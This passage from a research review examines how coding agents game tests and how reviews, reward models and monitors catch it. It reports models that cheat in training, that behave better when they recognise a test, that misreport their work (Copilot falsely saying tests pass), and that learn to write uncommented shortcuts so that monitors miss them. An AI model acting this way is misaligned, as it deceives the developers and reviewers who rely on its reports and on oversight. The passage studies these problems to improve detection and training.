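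Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks to new ones. The test had no comparison model trained without the faulty tasks, so it is hard to measure how much they contributed. A further audit flagged about half of the computer-use environments because they rewarded hacks or left room for them, and Anthropic removed these from future training until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed the problems partly because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find the hacks.

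### Rates in recent system cards

The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 give very different rates for different situations:

| Behaviour | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, in coding environments during training | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 0.06% of episodes |
| Attempted cheating, in environments shared with other recent models | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 20% of episodes |
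| Hacking in new computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 15% |
| Using a leaked answer without telling the user | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut in very hard hacking exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier Claude models, which had rewarded-cheating rates of 0.12% to 0.44%. But attempts to cheat were hundreds of times more common than rewarded cheating, so the low figure depends on the environments as well as the model. Both coding figures cover only attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, so they don't measure how often the model special-cased a test. A rate of 0.06% would still mean 600 rewarded episodes per million, and a method like GRPO strongly reinforces a single rewarded attempt when every other attempt at the task has failed.

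The 70.1% comes from coding tasks in which Anthropic had left the solution in the environment. A model could use the solution and still pass the test by saying where it came from, so the figure measures disclosure. The sample was small, and the difference from several other Claude models was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested cheating with security exercises rather than unit tests. OpenAI chose the hardest problems in a benchmark and hid a second copy of the target in the surrounding evaluation software. GPT-6 Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and never attacked the hidden copy. OpenAI warns that this zero rate doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. On separate coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra.

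A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, self-described tentative experiment on how often models take planted shortcuts. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 took them in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). For models like Fable 5.2, a low rate in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence of how they behave in everyday work.

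### Whether a reader of the patch would notice

Someone who reads only the final patch can detect some kinds of gaming but not others:

| Kind of gaming | In the final patch | In the record of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tests | Visible, if the reader sees the test files | Visible |
| Special-casing inputs or rigging comparisons | Visible, but can look like a legitimate exception | Visible, and the reasoning may state the purpose |
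| Ending the run early | Visible if the code to do so is in the patch | Visible |
| Copying a published fix | Looks like good work | Visible as a search or download |
| Writing a fix from memory | Looks like good work | Visible only if the reasoning mentions it |

Comparing patches can work well when the gaming is in the code. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for GSO, a benchmark on making programs run faster, where agents had removed features or tailored their code to the test data. Their detector uses a language model to compare each passing patch with an expert's patch, given the tests and a short rubric. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases of gaming on short programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added very little.

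Gaming is harder to detect in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models monitor for it by reading full records of runs in which agents had passed impossible tasks by gaming the tests. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting in Django, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave it priority and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

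A human reviewer could fall for the same explanation, though none of these studies tested people. The agent's own description of its work is also unreliable. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the flags looked like grader mistakes because the model described its solutions as honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from those the model said it had used.

Gaming can be hidden in a detail as small as an error message. In one run that Jain describes, an agent obtained the hidden tests and copied the exact message they required. A reviewer reading the patch would have no reason to object to the message, and might not mind even if they knew where it came from, since the wording harms nobody.

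Copied fixes are the hardest to catch by reading, because nothing in the code is wrong. METR's maintainers saw only finished patches, so they could not have noticed if an agent had found the original fix. Any such copying would have raised both the agent's test score and its merge rate. This may not matter to maintainers who only want the bug fixed, if the licence allows copying. But a developer who is training a model or measuring its ability needs to rule out copying, which neither passing tests nor reviewers' approval can do. This requires removing the answer from the environment before the run or inspecting the record afterwards.

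## Reviews and defects in working repositories

In everyday projects, the person who asks an agent for a change may also approve it, the automated checks may be broken or missing, and a bug may stay hidden for months. Records of this work show what people accepted and what they later had to repair, but they cannot provide error rates like those from staged reviews and laboratory experiments.

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The most studied part covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 fairly popular repositories, through July 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the rates describe earlier agents.

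### Merge rates by agent and task

According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rates below come from counts in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which added a sample of human pull requests from 810 of the repositories. The shares of bug fixes come from counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

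| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Share that were bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 20% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 25% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 26% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 40% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | – |

Codex dominates the average. Without it, the agents' merge rate falls from 71% to 51%.

Agents' merge rates differ partly because people gave them different kinds of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Bug fixes made up twice as large a share of Copilot's work as of Codex's. Task type doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because Devin, Cursor and Claude Code each had merge rates of only 71% to 75% on documentation.

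Tools may also open pull requests at different stages. If a tool opens one before it starts work, its failed attempts count as unmerged. With another tool, the user may discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to failures on the provider's side, a category that includes pull requests containing no code. In one case, Copilot had reached its usage limit.

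Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour, half of those on Devin's within 9 hours, and half of those on Copilot's within 13. A quick merge may mean that the change was simple, that the person merging it had already checked it, or that nobody read it closely. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) compared 64 features of 40,214 human and agent pull requests. They found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on merging, so a merge may partly reflect trust in the person who submitted the change.

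### Why projects rejected pull requests

Failed checks were the reason for only 17% of the 600 rejected pull requests that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* classified, and 18% of 326 unmerged bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026). The other pull requests had not necessarily passed their checks, since some projects may not have run any. But many of the recorded reasons could apply to a patch that passes every test. In some cases, another patch had already solved the problem, the project did not need the change, or a bot closed the pull request after a period of inactivity. Reviewers also judged some of the bug fixes incorrect.

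*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections. The agent had visibly failed in 35.7% of them, the project's workflow was the reason in 31.2%, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The agent's work was therefore at fault in between 36% and 69% of rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones involved a fault. A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found no explanation for 59 of 92 rejections. Only one pull request was explicitly closed because people lacked confidence in the AI's code.

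In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 5.6% of reviewers' comments on rejected pull requests were about security, compared with 3.1% on accepted ones. Comments about documentation and style were more common on accepted pull requests, perhaps because reviewers raise these points when they expect to merge the change after corrections.

### Merging despite failing checks or without review

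*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) covers 6,819 merged pull requests from four agents. It compares a project's core developers (the most active fifth by pull requests written and reviewed) with its peripheral developers (everyone else).

| State of the checks at merging | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
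| None ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Other outcome | 21.1% | 17.8% |

Developers merged about 37% of the pull requests that had either a failed check or no checks at all. On a benchmark, a failed test means a failed task, but a developer may know that the failure is unrelated to the change. A check may also concern only formatting, as with one Copilot patch that worked but did not follow the project's layout rules.

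Other merges look more like the result of fatigue. One developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests. Copilot wrongly reported that all tests were passing, and the developer pointed out the failures again. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing.

Only 22% of the merged pull requests had any review comments, and developers merged about three quarters without editing the agent's code. Neither figure shows how many changes went unread, because a reviewer can read a patch carefully and find nothing to comment on or change.

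Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed reviews over a longer period in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no recorded human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code receives more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

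### Reverts, fixes and vulnerabilities after merging

A bug in merged code is a false positive for the reviewer, and also for the tests if they ran and passed. Researchers cannot count such bugs directly, so they look for later commits that repair the code or undo (revert) it. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for commits whose messages mentioned a revert.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
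|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. As with merge rates, the agents' average depends heavily on Codex. It is 7.7% with Codex and 13.0% without it.

These figures are less precise than they look. Kraishan checked only the file that each pull request had changed most, so a flagged commit may have undone a different change to that file, and frequently edited files would be flagged more often. More than half of the agents' merged pull requests came from repositories outside the human sample.

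Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared agent and human code within the same projects. They followed each line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the commits that later changed or removed it. The overall rate of change did not differ significantly between agent and human lines, but bug-fixing commits changed agent lines at a 51% higher rate (95% confidence interval: 6% to 116%). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The rate of reverts did not differ significantly.

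*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It counts a merged pull request as needing a fix if another one repaired it within 30 days. A language model classified the candidate pairs, and a person who rechecked a sample agreed with 90% of the fixes it had identified. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise its finding that the odds of a fix were 62% higher for agent pull requests than for human ones in the same repositories, and that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes.

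Code can receive more fixes without having more bugs. Suppose 10% of agent changes and 10% of human changes are faulty, but half of the agents' faults are found and fixed and only a third of the human ones are. The fix rates would be 5% and 3.3%. Agent code would appear to need 50% more repairs, although it was no worse. This could happen if developers watch agent code more closely, or if agents keep working on code that they wrote earlier. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written.

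Automated scanners can find problems that nobody has noticed. Xia and Miller's scans found that agents introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than people did. For severe warnings, the difference was 51%. Agents also introduced 10% more warnings per line about vulnerable dependencies (outside packages that a project uses). Kraishan, by contrast, found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, less often in agent pull requests (2.9%) than in human ones (4.6%). Kraishan used simple text matching and counted affected pull requests, whereas Xia and Miller used dedicated scanners and adjusted for the amount of code. Both methods can flag harmless code and miss real vulnerabilities.

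Reviews also affect which code these comparisons include. If reviewers are stricter with agents, the agent code they merge may be as good as human code even when the agents submitted worse code overall. For example, projects merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests, and the merged ones were about as likely to be followed by a revert as merged human pull requests.

Xia and Miller found that lines written by agents changed faster, relative to lines written by humans, in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share. It includes all changes, including those made for new features. The six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation, and projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways too.

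### How the choice of method changes the result

Rahman and colleagues tested how much findings about the survival of AI-written code depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether each line or each pull request counted once. Code from Copilot and other agents that developers supervise tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together.

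They also reran the designs of five published studies on their own data, and in each case a single choice changed the result. Xia and Miller's finding about repairs depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agree with each other (0.69 to 0.72). In earlier work by Rahman and colleagues, a search for the keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed closely with one researcher's on 100 commits. Their result may well be right, but it needs to be confirmed with other methods.

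### What kinds of faults developers found

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) studied faults that developers blamed on AI. They searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixing issues due to Claude" and found 914 matches. Removing duplicates, deleted commits and messages that meant something else, such as an AI reporting a bug, left 230 cases. They added 453 exchanges from 299 ChatGPT conversations, found mostly by searching for apologies from the model, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI.

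The catalogue has 87 types of fault. Wrong behaviour accounts for 39% of the cases, code that does not build or run for about 25%, and poor maintainability for 12%. Of the 20 interviewees, 19 mentioned poor maintainability. Faults found in the commits had already entered a project, whereas developers noticed the ones in the conversations as they worked.

| Fault | Commits | Conversation exchanges |
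|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 |
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 15 | 47 |
| Requested feature missing or incomplete | 8 | 27 |
| Special case not handled | 13 | 25 |
| Too little error handling | 12 | 1 |

Unsuitable algorithms appear in 12% of the exchanges but only 3% of the commits, probably because developers who try the code soon see that it does not work. Weak error handling is more common in the commits than in the exchanges, perhaps because it causes no trouble until something unusual happens. Unhandled special cases appear in about 6% of both.

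In one case, Copilot updated the version number of a security library and replaced the checksum, a code that confirms a download is genuine, with an invented one. The script would have rejected the correct file. The new value looks as plausible as the old one, so a reviewer could detect the error only by looking up the real value or running the download. In another case, Copilot called the wrong function, but the developer mistook the problem for a data type error and later blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills".

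Interviewees also said that AI-written tests were often naive or left out important behaviour. When an agent writes both a patch and its tests, passing those tests may therefore be weak evidence that the patch is correct.

The catalogue does not give failure rates. Tufano and colleagues found only faults that somebody had noticed, attributed to AI and written about, and they had no comparable collection of human faults. Before discussion, two annotators who labelled the same commit agreed on at least one specific type of fault in only 44% of cases, so small differences in how often each type appears mean little.

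### Code review inside companies

Private companies may work differently from open-source projects. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet.

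After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become longer.

They attribute the difference to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests with changes requested rose from 13% to 25%.

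By a rough calculation, for every 100 pull requests before adoption, there would have been 123 after it. The number with no request for changes would have risen from 87 to about 92, so reviewers would have accepted only about 6% more pull requests as submitted.

The agents' code may have been worse. Pull requests did not grow significantly larger, so reviewers were not objecting more often simply because each one contained more code. But there are other explanations:

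- **Stricter rules.** One engineer told the researchers that their firm had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Reviewers may have rejected code that they would once have let through.
- **Less checking by authors.** Developers may submit an agent's code sooner than their own and leave reviewers to find mistakes that they would previously have corrected themselves.
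- **AI reviewers.** By March 2026, AI tools wrote 23% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes their comments, they could account for most of it.

The comparison between firms cannot separate these explanations if a firm changes its review rules when it adopts agents. Resolved issues are also an incomplete measure of output, because some useful work is never filed as an issue. Still, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found a similar pattern. AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised commits by a cumulative 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

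### What reviewers say

Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review and used a language model to analyse 3,100 of them. Many writers complain that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Some dislike spending more of their day reviewing and less programming, and open-source maintainers describe a flood of poor contributions. Others argue that AI can take over reviewing. Some worry that developers who stop reading code closely will no longer understand their own projects.

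These accounts cannot show how common each experience is, because people with strong opinions write more, companies promote their own products, and AI may have written some of the texts. The accounts are more useful for suggesting causes that researchers could test. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from them that the effect of agents on a project depends largely on its reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises review.

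In interviews by Tufano and colleagues, 19 of the 20 participants described code that looked valid but contained bugs that were hard to find by reading. Nine said they constantly had to check and debug the AI's work, which sometimes took up much of the time they had saved. Many therefore asked for code in small steps that they could review one at a time, and some had a second model check the first one's work.

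## Training with tests plus a second judge

A developer who trains a coding agent on test results can add a second judge, such as a model that reads the patch or a monitor that looks for cheating. The second judge might catch wrong patches that the tests accept, or recognize correct patches that they reject. How the developer combines the two verdicts into a single score, called a hybrid reward, partly determines which of these errors the judge can correct.

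### Ways to combine two verdicts

Let *T* be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the second judge's score, from 0 to 1. A weighted sum adds the two, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the tests:

r = wT + (1 − w)S

A gate counts the second score only if the tests pass:

r = T × S

A filter does not change the test reward but removes some attempts from training, such as those that score below a threshold *c*. It can also remove whole tasks.

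r = T if S ≥ c; otherwise the attempt is left out

A penalty subtracts an amount λ if a monitor detects cheating (*C* = 1) and nothing if it does not (*C* = 0):

r = T − λC

In the bill-splitting example, the Lump patch is wrong but passes the tests, and the Reversed patch is right but fails them. Suppose a second judge gives scores of 0.9 each to Spread and Reversed, 0.2 to Lump and 0.1 to Round-up. The table shows the rewards for Lump and Reversed, with the difference from the group's average in brackets.

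| Rule | Lump (wrong, passes) | Reversed (right, fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1.00 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.60 (+0.09) | 0.45 (−0.06) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.63 (+0.11) |
| Gate | 0.20 (−0.08) | 0 (−0.28) |
| Filter on attempts, c = 0.5 | left out | 0 (−0.50) |
| Filter on tasks | left out | left out |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 1.00 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |

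Only the weighted sum with *w* = 0.3 favours the correct patch that failed. A failing patch can outscore a passing one only if *w* is below 0.5, but then a wrong patch that fails the tests can also win if the second judge scores it highly enough. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, advises against sums that let a second score make up for failed tests. It favours designs like Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model's reasoning only if its program works. However, a gate like this can't help a correct patch that fails an unfair test.

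The exact form of a gate matters too. If the second score is a bonus on top of the test reward, so that *r* = *T*(1 + *S*), Lump's reward is 1.20 against a group average of 0.78, and training favours it again. The penalty changes nothing in this example because nobody cheated. It would cut the reward from 1 to −1 for the patch that hard-codes the answer for 1000 cents and three people.

### A reward model that reads the attempt

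Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to judge an agent's work without running any code. It reads the full record of an attempt, including the final patch, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

S = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

It learned from about 100,000 attempts by Qwen and Claude models, which the researchers had labelled using each task's fail-to-pass tests.

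Researchers often evaluate a reward model by having it pick the best of several attempts. When this one picked from 32 attempts at each task, Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. But a reward model that picks well does not necessarily train an agent well. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models whose picks raised scores by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. An agent trained with one of them improved smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

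Picking a winner uses only the top score, whereas training uses all of them. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, and the judge gives the correct ones 0.9 and 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.5. The top-scoring attempt is correct. But the average score is 0.575, so training would discourage the correct attempt that got 0.3 and slightly encourage the wrong one that got 0.6.

Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for the judge in this example and 1 for a perfect judge. The other is calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. For example, about 70% of attempts with a score of 0.7 should succeed. The reward model that worked in training had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other model's and about a third of the other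 model's calibration error.

That comparison covers one pair of reward models, which were trained on different data, so it cannot separate the effects of AUC and calibration. Both measures also have limitations. Perfectly calibrated scores do not always train the agent, on average, in the same direction as the true verdicts, although Shum and colleagues present a derivation in which they do. For example, a judge that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but all its advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. The researchers calculated AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together, so a judge could score well partly by recognising easy tasks, but training depends on telling apart attempts at the same task.

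### What the reward model added to the tests

For training, Shum and colleagues combined the score with the test result:

- r = 1 + S if the patch passes the tests
- r = S if it fails
- r = −0.5 + S if the agent does not finish

For finished attempts, this reward is *T* + *S*, which is twice the weighted sum with *w* = 0.5. The doubling makes no difference once the training method divides by the standard deviation. A failing patch never outranks a passing one, because it earns at most 1 and a passing patch earns at least 1.

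They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of reward. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 54.8% of tasks with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. The combination also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark, % solved | Tests and reward model | Tests only | Reward model only | Poorly calibrated reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
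| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.5 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 tasks, which could be partly luck, but the consistent order across benchmarks makes a real benefit more likely.

It is less clear that the reward model corrected the tests' mistakes, because it learned from test verdicts and could inherit their errors. It might avoid errors specific to one task. For instance, if a test rejects a good patch because of the wording of an error message, the reward model may still score the patch highly, since similar patches will have passed elsewhere. But if tests in most projects miss security holes, the reward model will learn to miss them too.

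The gain could also come from groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because the reward model's scores still differ there. Training divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences count as much as large ones. For example, if a group consists of two passing attempts with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1. This fits the researchers' explanation that the reward model gives finer-grained feedback. It also means that what the agent learns from these groups depends entirely on the reward model's scores, however uncertain they are.

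Because these gains were all measured with tests, they don't show that the agent's passing patches contained fewer errors or that maintainers would have merged more of them.

### Choosing among finished attempts

A second judge can also help after training, by choosing which of an agent's attempts to submit. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of tasks. A judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have scored 64.4%.

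One judge was a second agent that wrote new tests for each issue, which the researchers used alongside the project's existing tests. The other was a reward model that read the record of the attempt and the patch. Choosing with the tests gave a score of 43.7%, choosing with the reward model gave 42.8%, and combining them gave 51.0%. The combined rule first discards all but the *n* attempts that the reward model scores highest, and then removes those that do worst on the existing tests. It ranks the rest by

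number of new tests passed + S

Since *S* is at most 1, its main role in this sum is to break ties.

Ties were common because the new tests rarely separated good patches from bad ones. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Discarding attempts with low reward-model scores limited the damage and raised the final result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

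The reward model had a different weakness because much of its skill came from parts of the record other than the patch. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, the score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case, the full model accepted a wrong SymPy patch while attending most to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases.

In this experiment, the second judge helped with both kinds of error in the generated tests. It separated wrong patches from right ones that passed the same tests, and it reduced the influence of toxic tests. The benchmark's hidden tests measured the result, so errors in those tests went uncorrected.

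The benefit may not carry over to training, because an agent in training, unlike a finished attempt, could adapt to the judge. It could learn to announce success more confidently, much as the arithmetic models learned to write "Certainly". The reward model that Shum and colleagues used in training also reads the agent's account of its work, so it could have the same weakness.

### Rubrics for the steps of an attempt

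*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to judge how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Two agents can pass the same tests even if one repeats commands, tries to open files that don't exist and has to fix its own mistakes. A reward based only on the final test result is the same for both.

At each step, the researchers' agent proposed several possible actions. A language model scored each action from 0 to 4 on four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. The agent carried out the action with the highest average score. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the tests, then fine-tuned the agent to imitate 500 of them. This combines a test filter with a second judge, but it is not reinforcement learning, because the agent only imitates successful attempts and gets no negative reward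 for failures.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified, % passed |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0 |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 36.6 |
| The same, with the judge choosing among 3 actions | 39.3 |
| The same, with the judge choosing among 5 actions | 42.6 |

The agent trained with five choices per step also made avoidable errors on fewer tasks (27.8%, versus 32.7% with tests alone) and needed about three fewer steps per task. When Huang and colleagues started from a stronger model with a 48.0% pass rate, training on test results alone lowered the rate to 46.8%, and adding the judge raised it to 50.6%.

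The judge had access to the gold patch while it chose the actions, so some of the gain may have come from steering the agent towards the known fix rather than from the rubric. Choosing among several actions also takes more computation than accepting the first, although every version trained on the same number of attempts.

The researchers kept or discarded each attempt based on whether it passed the tests, even when the tests were wrong, and did not use the judge to correct those verdicts. By steering the agent well, the judge may have made it less common for wrong patches to pass, but the table again shows only an improvement in passing tests.

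### Removing tasks with faulty tests

The second judge can be used before training starts, to filter tasks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team built an agent that inspects each task's repository and tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. On tasks that people had labelled, its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% for judging the instructions and 81% for judging the tests.

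Training on the filtered tasks improved a Qwen model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. As in the SWE-Gym audit, tasks the model never solved were more often faulty. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a filter applied after the agent has made some attempts. It reviews the solutions to check the test results and keeps only tasks with both successes and failures.

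Filtering keeps a model from learning from some false positives and false negatives, but it doesn't correct wrong verdicts. Tests were also used to measure Qwen's gain, and SWE-Bench Pro had many faulty tests.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty discourages cheating only if it outweighs what cheating earns. Suppose that cheating always passes the tests and honest attempts pass at a rate *q*. A monitor flags a share *a* of cheating attempts and a share *b* of honest ones. Cheating then earns 1 − λ*a* on average and honest work earns *q* − λ*b*, so honest work pays better if

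λ > (1 − q) / (a − b)

The denominator is the monitor's J. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, the penalty must be larger than 1 when J is 0.8 and larger than 2 when J is 0.4. Hard tasks need larger penalties because honest attempts at them rarely pass.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of several sizes. Their monitor reads internal states as the model writes code and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the model is to be taking a shortcut. The reward is the visible test result minus λ times that score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on contest problems, some with faulty visible tests that only a shortcut could pass. They then evaluated it on 60 new problems with correct tests.

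| Penalty, λ | Passes won by cheating | Attempts that were honest and passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 15.6% |

With a λ of 1 or less, cheating that the monitor detects can still earn more than an honest failure. The larger penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the rate of honest, correct solutions almost tripled. The monitor did not use the hidden tests when scoring attempts, so they provide good evidence that the penalty removed false positives. However, a language model decided which attempts were honest. The agent's prompt also described printing the expected outputs of the example inputs as success. With a neutral prompt, the agent took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts, so the experiment does not show how much a penalty would help an agent without that permission.

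A penalty can also train the model to evade the monitor. When Jiang and colleagues used a simple monitor based on word frequencies, the model learned to write shortcuts with hardly any comments. After 240 steps, this monitor gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating accounted for 46% of passes in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise found that monitors with random errors worked as well as or better than realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A model could learn to exploit the realistic monitors' errors.

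### Penalising cheating or leaving it out

When a monitor flags an attempt, a developer can leave it out of training instead of penalising it. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier project by the same three researchers, compared the two approaches. The researchers gave a small Qwen model programming problems with a loophole that let its answer redefine the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in every run, and after training it cheated on about 79% of new problems.

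When the monitor had perfect information, cheating fell to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with a filter. Across all the monitors, including inaccurate ones, cheating rose above 20% in four filtered runs but only one penalised run. A filter prevents a cheating attempt from earning a reward, but it doesn't discourage cheating. Some attempts redefined the test function and also solved the problem. The filter let these through, and redefining the function became more common.

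Filtering harmed the model's programming ability less than penalizing did, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy. A false alarm wastes an attempt under a filter, but discourages honest code under a penalty. The researchers measured both cheating and programming ability with the full set of correct tests. They did only three runs per setting, and results varied a lot between runs.

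### Qwen's monitor for cheating

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team applied a penalty to an agent working on whole repositories. The team had already removed later project history and blocked the internet for tasks that did not need it, but the agent still found shortcuts. When it retrieved material from the published solution, it passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% across all attempts. When it tampered with the tests or grading software, it passed less often than average.

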